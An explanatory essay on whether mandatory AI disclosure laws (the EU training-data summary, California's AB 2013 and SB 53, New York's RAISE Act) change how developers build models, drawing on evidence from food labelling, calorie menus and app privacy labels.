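# Do mandatory disclosure labels change how AI developers build and train models?

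## Food labels and AI disclosure laws

A disclosure label is information that a law requires a producer to publish about its product, in a set form or on set subjects. Packaged food in the United States has carried one since 1994, and AI developers now face similar duties. The European Union requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. California requires a comparable summary and, from the largest developers, an account of how they manage severe risks. New York will require such an account from January 2027. Supporters often compare these laws to nutrition labels. People disagree about whether the laws change the data and safety work that go into the models, or mostly the documents that accompany them.

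How a disclosure law should be written depends on whether its labels are meant to inform shoppers or change what producers make. A label for shoppers has to be short, use the same units on every product and appear where people choose. A label meant to change what producers make could work even if no shopper read it, as long as it disclosed a figure that the producer would rather not print and could afford to change. *Consumer Information and Labeling*, an overview from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, says that mandatory labels may help people choose food that suits them better or may lead suppliers to change the food. It also gives the usual argument for making labels mandatory, which is that suppliers have little reason to volunteer facts that buyers would hold against a product.

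Five terms cover the ways a label might act, or fail to:

- User choice: people read the label, switch products and so reward better producers. A shopper compares two cereals and buys the one with half the sugar.
- Reformulation: a producer changes the make-up of an existing product. A soup company puts less salt in the tomato soup it already sells. For AI, this means changing a model's training data, training or safety work.
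- Menu change: the average improves because producers add and drop products, while those that stay are the same as before. A burger chain adds a salad, drops its largest milkshake and leaves the burgers alone.
- Outside pressure: regulators, litigants, business buyers, investors, journalists or researchers act on what the label discloses. A school district refuses to buy snacks above a certain sodium content.
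- Paper compliance: the producer meets the rule by changing documents. A pizza chain pays for calorie counts, reprints its menus and goes on making the same pizzas.

If the cereal sold in a country becomes less sugary on average, shoppers may have switched to less sugary brands, companies may have changed their recipes, or new brands may have replaced old ones. These changes can happen together, and researchers can distinguish them only by following individual products over time.

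### The food laws

The US Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act in 1990. To carry it out, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed the Nutrition Facts panel, a box with a fixed layout that gives the calories in a serving and the amounts of nutrients such as fat and sodium. The USDA Economic Research Service counts only two changes to the panel since it appeared in 1994. The first, in 2006, added a line for trans fat, which is found mainly in partly hydrogenated oils and is linked to heart disease. Producers may print zero on that line if a serving holds less than half a gram, which gave them a definite threshold to get below. The second was a redesign, finalised by the FDA in 2016, with a new line for added sugars. Large manufacturers had until January 2020 to adopt it, and small ones until January 2021. Food without a proper panel counts as misbranded, and the FDA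 can go to court to seize it.

Restaurant labelling rules came later, when some US cities and states began to require calorie counts on chain menus in the late 2000s. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 authorised a national rule, which replaced the local ones and has applied to chains with 20 or more locations since 7 May 2018.

Since June 2016, Chile has required a black octagonal warning with the words "high in" on the front of any packaged food that exceeds a legal limit for calories, sugars, saturated fat or sodium. The government lowered the limits in stages, cutting the sugar limit for solid food from 22.5 grams per 100 grams in 2016 to 10 grams in 2019. Producers who break the rule face fines under the national health code. The same law restricts advertising of the marked foods to children and bans their sale in schools, so it is hard to attribute any later changes to the octagons alone.

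England's menu rule took effect on 6 April 2022. Restaurants, cafés and takeaways with 250 or more employees must show calories where customers choose their food, and a business that ignores a notice to comply risks a £2,500 penalty.

All of these labels are based on physical quantities. A laboratory can measure the sodium in a soup, for example, and a gram of sodium is the same in every brand.

### How the comparison reached AI

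Researchers applied the idea of food labels to AI several years before legislators took an interest. In 2018 Sarah Holland, Ahmed Hosny and colleagues proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard overview of a dataset's "ingredients": where the data came from, which variables it holds, how they are distributed and how they relate to each other. They wrote it for data specialists deciding what to train a model on, and hoped it would raise the quality of datasets generally. The label was meant to inform developers, as food labels inform shoppers, but the laws now require developers to make the disclosures, as food companies do.

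Two other proposals from 2018 influenced practice just as much. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrows an idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing how it performs and under what conditions. It lists questions about why somebody made a dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document published with a model that describes its uses, limits and tests, with results broken down by groups of people where that matters. Both were voluntary, but model cards caught on with developers, and California and New York now accept disclosures required by their safety laws in model cards.

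### How developers make a model

A developer first collects text, images, code and other data. It copies this data from the web with automated crawlers, buys or licenses it, takes it from users of its services, or generates it with other models (synthetic data). It then filters out duplicates, spam, illegal material and sometimes text on dangerous subjects. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce its errors. Later training uses far smaller sets of chosen examples and graded answers to teach the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. The developer then tests the model and releases it, though in practice testing and later training overlap.

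Developers do most data curation (choosing, licensing, filtering, cleaning and documenting data) before pretraining, with a smaller round when they pick examples for later training. Some safety work happens during filtering, but most comes later, when developers train the model further, test it, protect its weights from theft and decide whether to release it.

A soup company can put less salt in next week's batch, but an AI developer that dislikes how its training data will look in public has no dependable way to remove a source from a finished model without training again. A training-data summary due on release day can therefore affect the data only if the developer plans for it months ahead or applies the lesson to its next model. Tests and the later stages of training are easier to change close to release.

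### What the AI laws require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has the widest reach. It binds anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use, or substantially modifies one, and offers it to Californians, free or paid. It has no exemption for small companies, though it does exempt some security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post documentation on its own website before release, and the duty covers systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, lists twelve subjects. On six of them the developer has to describe something:

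- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers
- the types of data
- the period of collection
- the dates of first use

The other six cover whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; whether the data contain personal information; whether they contain aggregate consumer information; whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose; and whether the developer used synthetic data.

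The law sets no template for disclosures and no unit of measurement except the count of data points. It also doesn't require developers to report how good the data are. Its purpose is still close to that of a nutrition label. Perkins Coie, a law firm, quotes the aim of letting people "compare competing systems and services". But the summaries that OpenAI and xAI have posted so far name broad groups of sources, which gives users little to compare.

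AB 2013 is in force but under challenge. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that the law compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague and takes trade secrets. California replies, according to the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), that the summaries are factual product disclosures, which courts should judge by a less strict test, and that they help people work out where a system's biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief in the case. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes transparency laws as a help to users "as both consumers and citizens", which goes beyond helping them choose products. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data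 law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. That question probably matters most here, because a state that can require only general descriptions cannot require enough detail for anyone to tell a carefully built dataset from a careless one.

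The EU's training-data summary has a different reader. The AI Act requires it of every provider that places a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, on the EU market, open-source models included. The European Commission describes the audience as "parties with legitimate interests" and gives copyright holders as its example, though it also mentions rights under data protection, consumer protection and non-discrimination law. Providers must use a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

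- general information about the provider, the model, and the types and rough size of the data
- a list of sources, covering public and private datasets, scraped web content, user data and synthetic data
- an account of certain processing steps, including the removal of illegal content

For web data, the provider must name its crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped; small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. This list is the easiest item to check in either data law. It is much more informative to a newspaper, which can look for its own name and may have grounds to act if it finds it, than to a person choosing between two chatbots. The provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the market. If it later trains the model on new data that change the summary, it must publish an update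 every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may declare gaps where they cannot recover the information despite their best efforts.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires disclosures about safety rather than training data. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, which are broad, general models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every developer of one must publish a short report at release with facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over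 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new frontier model, these larger developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

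SB 53 goes beyond labelling because a large developer must keep to the framework it publishes or face a penalty. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the law sets no minimum for them. It is as if a soup company could pick its own salt limit but would be liable for exceeding it. Some of the reporting is not public. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

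New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian text, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The amending bill, also published by the New York State Senate, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and rules out private lawsuits under the act. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with that office and pay its costs.

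The four laws differ in both their contents and their penalties. AB 2013 has no penalty clause of its own. Popular AI cites an Assembly committee analysis that names California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce AB 2013, and a request by the state's justice department for enforcement funding.

| Law | Duties apply from | Main intended reader | Form | Highest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
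| AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Users | Free text on twelve subjects | None in the law; $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | AGORA |
| EU training-data summary | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Rights holders | Compulsory template | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | The public and state officials | Free text on set subjects | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
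| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public and state officials | Free text on set subjects | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and a week later its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which starts in 2027. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would go beyond disclosure, adding independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). The state laws may not last in their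 present form, because a draft US Senate bill would override them, much as the national menu rule displaced the local ones. The bill would replace them with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

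## The view that labels work through users' choices

Supporters of the user-choice view think markets fail to reward careful producers because buyers cannot tell which products were made carefully. A shopper cannot taste exactly how much salt is in a loaf of bread, and a user cannot tell from a chatbot's answers what its developer trained it on. Buyers therefore will not pay more for the careful product, and its producer bears the extra cost without earning more. Supporters expect a label to let buyers tell the products apart. Some buyers then switch, and the producers who lose sales improve their products to win those buyers back.

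AB 2013's backers made this argument. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, said that people had good reason to ask how developers make AI systems and whether the systems are better than what they replace. Her statement, printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists three uses for the disclosures: comparing rival systems, deciding whether to trust a system, and working around its shortcomings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an analysis from two months earlier, says that Californians do not know which data went into which product and so "cannot make informed decisions when purchasing AI products".

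Labels can work through users' choices only if people notice the label, understand it, and care enough to buy something else. Producers then have to see the lost sales and respond by improving the product, rather than by cutting its price or advertising more. Researchers have tested how buyers respond, mostly in restaurants, much more thoroughly than how producers respond.

### Why good producers don't simply tell

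If quality is profitable once buyers can see it, good producers should already be publishing the facts, and no law should be necessary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed a strong version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose products' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point they expect to get. A seller can prove its score at no cost or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. If all sellers keep quiet, buyers expect the average, 50, and pay $50. A seller with a score of 80 can then earn another $30 by publishing, and every other seller above 50 also gains by publishing. Once they have all published, the products without a published score are the ones below 50. Their average is 25, so buyers now pay only $25 for them, and sellers between 25 and 50 do better by publishing. The average for the rest then falls to 12.5, and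 the next group publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the very worst product has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers assume that any product without a published score is the worst.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and believable, buyers know that the seller has the information, and they draw the right conclusion when the seller doesn't share it. Suppose half of the buyers never notice a missing score and keep assuming it is 50. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 33. Products below that score are worth about $17 on average. The wary half of buyers would pay $17 for one of them and the other half would pay $50, for an average of about $33. Sellers with scores under 33 therefore gain nothing by publishing, so a third of sellers never publish and, on average, sell their products for twice what they are worth.

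Real people behave more like the second case. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. On average they correctly predicted how the others would react, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Shoppers seldom get such feedback. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's lifetime costs. The customer would have to think to ask about the charts the salesman did not show.

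Among restaurants, too, one chain's voluntary disclosure did not lead all the others to disclose. McDonald's chose to put calories on its menus in 2012, but the five comparison chains in *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* still did not list them when the study ended in 2014.

The other assumptions also fail for AI. Publishing details of training data can harm a developer by helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to describe the data behind its GPT-4 model in 2023. When a developer has a plausible reason for silence, users can't treat that silence as an admission that something is wrong with the data. They also can't be sure that the developer knows what the data contains. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* which reports that many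 companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it.

So there is a good case for making disclosure compulsory. But the inattention that stops unravelling can also lead users to ignore the label. Reading a printed number is easier than drawing a conclusion from a missing one, so some people who wouldn't notice a missing number will use a printed one. Experiments are needed to measure how many.

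### What calorie counts do to orders

The calorie count on a menu is close to an ideal label for influencing buyers' choices. It is a single number in a familiar unit, appears when the buyer is choosing, and concerns the buyer's own health.

Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review, covers 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. Eighteen were randomised trials, and 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants measured what people selected. With labels, people chose 11 fewer calories from a typical 600-calorie meal, a cut of 1.8%. Cochrane rates the certainty of this result as high. The estimated reduction in what people ate is larger, at 35 calories, but it comes from smaller studies, mostly in laboratories, and the reviewers have little confidence in it. Their main search ended in August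 2021, before England's menu rule took effect.

Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested that rule in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*. They questioned 6,578 customers leaving restaurants, pubs, cafés and fast-food outlets in four parts of England, about half in 2021 and half in 2022. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they found that customers bought 11 more calories in 2022 than in 2021, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error runs from a fall of 27 calories to a rise of 50, so the study could have missed a cut as small as Cochrane's. It also had no comparison group, and the first interviews came soon after Covid restrictions ended, when people may not have been eating out as usual.

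Their figures on attention are more useful. The share of customers who noticed calorie labels rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, but even after the rule, only 209 of 3,270 customers, or about one in sixteen, said they had used the labels to decide what to buy. For so few people to lower the average order by 11 calories, each would have to order about 175 fewer calories, perhaps by skipping a small side dish. Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy*, found higher use in England, where the share of people using nutrition information rose from 8.0% to 13.5% between 2020 and 2022, though most customers still didn't use it.

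American sales records show somewhat larger effects. *Estimating the effect of calorie menu labeling on calories purchased* (Petimar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 49 million transactions at 104 fast-food restaurants in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi. The company that ran them added calories to its menus in April 2017, a year before the national deadline. The average order, which often fed more than one person, came to 1,490 calories. It fell by 60 calories straight after labelling but then gradually rose, and a year later it was only 23 calories below the earlier trend. Side dishes accounted for most of the initial fall, while calories from sugary drinks didn't drop.

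With a second year of sales data, Petimar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a different result in *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals*. They found another drop when the national rule took effect in May 2018, and by April 2019 the average order was 73 calories, or 4.7%, below the trend in earlier sales. This result depends heavily on how the trend is estimated, because there were no unlabelled restaurants to compare with. When the researchers used one year of earlier sales instead of two, they found a 43-calorie rise instead of a 73-calorie fall.

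The follow-up also shows that customers cut back by buying fewer items per order, while the items they did buy had no fewer calories than before. Eating less may be good for them, but it doesn't help a competitor that sells a lower-calorie burger. The user-choice view depends on people switching from worse products to better ones, which this franchise's customers apparently didn't do.

Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants*, had the comparison group that the franchise studies lacked. Across 2,329 restaurants of a single chain, labelled menus were associated with 25 fewer calories per order than unlabelled ones, and the gap did not shrink in the second year. The newest English study, *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026), is much less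 precise. It tracked the purchases of a consumer panel of about 7,500 people, with small independent outlets in Scotland and Wales as the comparison. It found no evidence of a change in England, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 471 calories a week to a rise of 280, on a base of about 2,350. An effect of 1.8%, or 42 calories a week, would be far too small for it to detect.

Nearly all of this evidence is consistent with a real effect of one or two per cent. An effect that small might be worthwhile across a whole population, as Cochrane argues, but a restaurant manager would struggle to spot it in weekly sales figures.

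### Privacy labels on apps

Software is a closer comparison with AI, because people can't see what an app does with their data either. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they submit a new or updated app to its App Store. The label sorts the data an app collects into three categories: data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to their identity, and data not linked to it. This is a company rule, not a law, but developers must follow it to sell through the App Store.

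The privacy labels on iPhone apps have not been easy to use. In *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), Shikun Zhang, Yuanyuan Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing layout led people to misread the labels. Users also saw no connection between the labels and the settings that control what an app can do.

Even so, the labels may have affected demand. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang (2021), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps, which had no such label at the time. After an app's label appeared, its weekly iPhone downloads fell by about 14% relative to Android. The fall was greater for apps that collected more data and for apps with close substitutes, which suggests that people act on a label when they have an alternative. This is probably the best evidence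 from software that labels change users' choices, and the response is much larger than any menu study found.

Developers did not respond to Apple's privacy labels as the theory predicts. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple's privacy changes. The average number of tracking libraries, which are ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies, stayed about the same. Apps did lose access to the iPhone's advertising identifier, but this was because Apple started blocking it unless the user agreed to tracking, not because of the labels.

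Many of the labels were also wrong. Developers fill them in themselves, and Kollnig and colleagues found tracking code in most of the apps that claimed to collect no data. Calorie counts have a similar but milder problem. Food Standards Scotland's *Rapid Evidence Review* describes laboratory tests of English menu items in which 35% fell outside the legal tolerance of 20% either way. Anyone with a laboratory can detect a false calorie count, and a researcher with the right tools can watch an app send data, but a false account of training data is harder to expose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, so outsiders who have only the finished model cannot reliably work out what it was trained on.

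### Choosing between AI models

There is little direct evidence on how labels affect people's choice of AI system. The closest to a field trial is part of *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 study of model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards, then wrote detailed ones for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, though the association was moderate.

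The models had not changed, so downloaders were responding to the documentation alone. That is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to write model cards, but it is much weaker evidence that users prefer models with better training data or greater safety. A good card explains how to run a model, which is reason enough to download it, and the researchers added cards to all 42 models rather than giving some favorable cards and others unfavorable ones. The downloaders were also mostly people who build software. A better test for the general public would offer people two chatbots of similar price and ability, vary what the labels disclosed about data or safety, and record which one they were still using a month later.

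Even without such a test, there are several reasons to expect a weaker response than in restaurants. People can see a chatbot's price and judge much of what they want from it by trying it. They find out within minutes whether it writes working code or a good letter. Most of them care about training data only because it affects the results. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce made this point in opposing AB 2013, arguing that training a model on certain data does not guarantee that it will do a particular job well.

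Other things a label might disclose do not make the user's own results worse. When a developer copies a novelist's books without permission, the novelist is harmed, but the user gets a model that writes better. The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 would fall on the public at large, and one customer who switches to a safer developer hardly reduces them. A shopper who avoids sugar gets the whole benefit, whereas an AI user who avoids a careless developer gets very little of it and may have to accept a weaker model. Some people will avoid such developers on principle, as some buy fair-trade coffee, but principle is a much weaker motive than one's own health.

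Privacy is the main exception, because the data may be the user's own. But AB 2013's question about personal information is unlikely to distinguish one chatbot from another, because the honest answer is yes for almost any model trained on much of the web. The same is true of its question about copyright. If the leading developers all start with similar collections of web pages, their summaries will look alike, and users who dislike what they read will have no better alternative.

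An early version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing this with a "high-level summary" of all the datasets together, because competitors might combine the separate descriptions to work out a developer's recipe. The change protected trade secrets but removed detail that might have set one product apart from another. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, warned that because the bill set no format, developers might publish documents so technical that they would be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer".

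Where a label appears also matters. In Boston University's *When Is More Information Actually Helpful?*, an interview about research on food labels, the researcher argues that useful information has to be available when people decide, without extra effort. A calorie count is on the menu when a diner orders, but an AB 2013 summary is on the developer's website, where a person signing up for a chatbot has no reason to look.

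Many people affected by AI don't choose it. The California Labor Federation supported AB 2013 partly because employers use AI to decide whom to hire and to evaluate staff. A job applicant can read the summary for the system that rejected them, but only the employer can choose a different one.

### Two replies

Defenders of the view can answer that labels can work even if most people don't read them. A cereal company sells the same recipe to everyone, so it may cut the sugar for all its customers to avoid losing a small group of careful shoppers. This argument suits AI better than food in one respect, because cleaner ingredients cost more for every box sold, whereas a developer pays for most of its data curation once per model, however many people use it. A developer that earns $2 billion a year from a chatbot and would lose 3% of that, or $60 million, over careless use of data would spend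 $20 million to fix the problem. A developer earning $20 million would lose only $600,000 at the same rate, so it would not pay for the same fix. The pressure should therefore be strongest on the largest developers, whose practices also matter most.

A careful minority of users can push a developer to change its training only if they have a better product to switch to and the developer can't satisfy them separately. The second condition can easily fail. When menus list calories, a restaurant can add a salad for customers who count them and leave the other dishes unchanged. Similarly, a chatbot company can offer a setting that keeps a user's conversations out of its training data. Users who care will turn it on and stay, and the company can keep training on everyone else's conversations.

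The other reply, which has some support, is that labels fail because they are badly designed. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a review of reviews, reports a meta-analysis by Sinclair and colleagues in which calorie numbers alone had no statistically significant effect on what people selected. When menus added context or interpretation, people selected 67 fewer calories. The margin of error is wide, from 18 to 117, but excludes zero. Chile's black octagons and Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E on a green-to-red scale, also provide interpretation for shoppers.

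Simple grades do not change everyone's choices, however. Research described by Boston University included a field study of more than 200,000 fast-food meals. Of the consumers the researchers asked, 85% said Nutri-Score helped them eat better, but in practice it mainly changed the choices of people who already cared about nutrition. It improved the meals of middle-class customers but had no effect, or even a slightly harmful one, among less privileged customers. Similarly, people who say in surveys that they want AI companies to be more open may not act on what those companies disclose.

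A simple label for AI would also need something simple to report. Nutri-Score uses a fixed formula to turn measured amounts of sugar, salt and other nutrients into a letter. AB 2013 requires twelve kinds of description, and no agreed formula turns them into a grade. A single fact would be easier to put on a label, such as whether the company trains its models on users' conversations unless they object. The answer is yes or no, it affects the person reading it, it can differ between rival chatbots, and it would fit on a sign-up page.

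## The view that labels work by making producers change the product

A company that learns its cereal will need a sugar warning from next year may cut the sugar before any shopper sees the warning. People who hold this view expect much of the benefit of labelling to come from such changes, which also affect customers who ignore labels. Studies that only compare what people order with and without a label don't measure these changes.

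Regulators also expect labels to lead to reformulation. In its impact analysis for the 2016 Nutrition Facts panel, the FDA predicted that companies would change their recipes in response, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children and Adolescents?* The agency has since proposed a nutrition box for the front of packages, and *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria on the Labeling of Foods?*, a commentary on the plan, describes reformulation as one of the main purposes of such labels.

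### Why companies act before shoppers do

The most obvious motive is the fear of lost sales. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* (2025), a study of Mexico's warning labels, describes companies cutting sugar, salt or fat to print fewer warnings and lose fewer customers. Some evidence from Chile supports this motive. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals there and found that companies were more likely to reformulate those that shoppers believed were low in sugar or calories. Companies stood to lose the most sales on these cereals, because buyers would learn something new from a warning.

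Rivals' claims give producers a separate reason to change a product. Once every packet must show an amount, a company with a low figure can advertise it. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that the share of new food products with a voluntary health or nutrition claim fell from 34.6% in 1989 to 25.2% in 2001, after the Nutrition Facts panel appeared, and then rose to 43.1% by 2010. Claims that a food contained no trans fat were part of the rise. A company selling crackers with 2 grams of trans fat is at a disadvantage if the next box on the shelf says "0 g" in large letters, even if few shoppers read the nutrition panels.

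A company may also worry about its reputation, because one embarrassing figure on a label can affect how people see the whole company, including products that don't carry the figure. This motive is hard to test, since worry about sales may lead a company to change a recipe in the same way.

Finally, a company that has to publish a figure must first find out what it is. A manager who sees the figure for the first time may discover that a cheap change would improve it. Food companies usually know their recipes, so this probably matters less for them than for AI developers, many of whom reportedly don't document their training data even internally. Learning is also the only one of these motives that would remain if the company sent its figures only to a regulator.

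### What the pooled studies found

Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, combined 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries. Most of the studies measured what people bought or ate. Only six measured what companies put in their products, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Study: What kind of impact does food labeling have on consumption?* (2019)

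| Outcome | Average change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options people consumed | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
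| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The fall in trans fat is by far the largest effect in the analysis, but it comes from three studies, and the true average could be from about 38% to 91%. The sodium result comes from four studies, and the range of plausible effects extends almost to zero. The researchers found no significant change in products' calories, saturated fat, sugar or fibre, though Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) notes that few studies had looked at these.

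Such results do not rule out a useful effect. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, uses a pooled estimate that labelling cut the calories in products by 0.9%. The margin of error runs from a 4.9% cut to a 3.1% rise. That range includes a 3% cut, which would be larger than the 1.8% reduction Cochrane found in the calories people select when they see calorie labels.

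The consumer results come from many more studies, but many of these were not randomised, and the restaurant studies often covered a single meal. The 6.6% fall in calories is more than three times Cochrane's figure, which suggests that weaker studies overstate the effect of labels. If so, the industry figures could be too high as well.

Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher on the meta-analysis, pointed out that sodium and artificial trans fat are both additives. A company can put less salt in its soup, but the calories in a pizza come mostly from the cheese and dough. Similarly, an AI developer could drop one dubious dataset much more easily than it could give up text from the web.

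The studies disagree about whether the design of the label matters. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and compulsory ones, but they had only six industry studies and so little chance of detecting one. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 26 articles on reformulation. The two articles on labels that gave numbers without interpretation found no effect on recipes, while all but one of the articles on labels with some interpretation, such as a warning or a traffic light, found at least some effect.

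Voluntary labels seem to do little to change products. The University of Pennsylvania's *Comment on “Nutrition Labelling Policies: WHO Guideline”* (2024), which argues for compulsory warnings, cites the voluntary Health Star Rating in Australia and New Zealand. Within a few years, companies had cut the sodium in products that carried the rating by only 1.4% in Australia and 4% in New Zealand. The comment also notes that companies put voluntary labels mostly on their healthier products. A company can therefore avoid showing a bad rating by leaving the label off its least healthy products instead of changing them.

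### Trans fat

Trans fat labelling is the best-known success for the reformulation view. Most trans fat came from partly hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers make by passing hydrogen through vegetable oil until it thickens. The oil was cheap, kept well and gave biscuits and pastry a good texture. Shoppers couldn't taste the trans fat, and they couldn't find the amount on the packet until the FDA added it to the Nutrition Facts panel. The agency published its rule in July 2003 and gave companies until 1 January 2006 to comply.

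The half-gram threshold for printing zero made small cuts very valuable to some companies. If a cracker has 0.6 grams of trans fat per serving, cutting that to 0.4 grams lets the company print zero on the label and advertise it. Someone who eats five servings still gets 2 grams, but the company gains nothing on the label by removing the rest.

Some companies replaced the old oil with palm oil, which is firm without added hydrogen but high in saturated fat. Others used blends, or oil from soybeans and sunflowers bred to keep longer. Saturated fat is also bad for the heart, though less so than trans fat, so switching to palm oil was a smaller improvement than shoppers might have assumed from a zero on the trans fat line. The panel offered some protection because saturated fat already had its own line, and a company that switched had to print the higher figure. Few of the pooled studies measured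 saturated fat, and those that did showed no significant rise overall.

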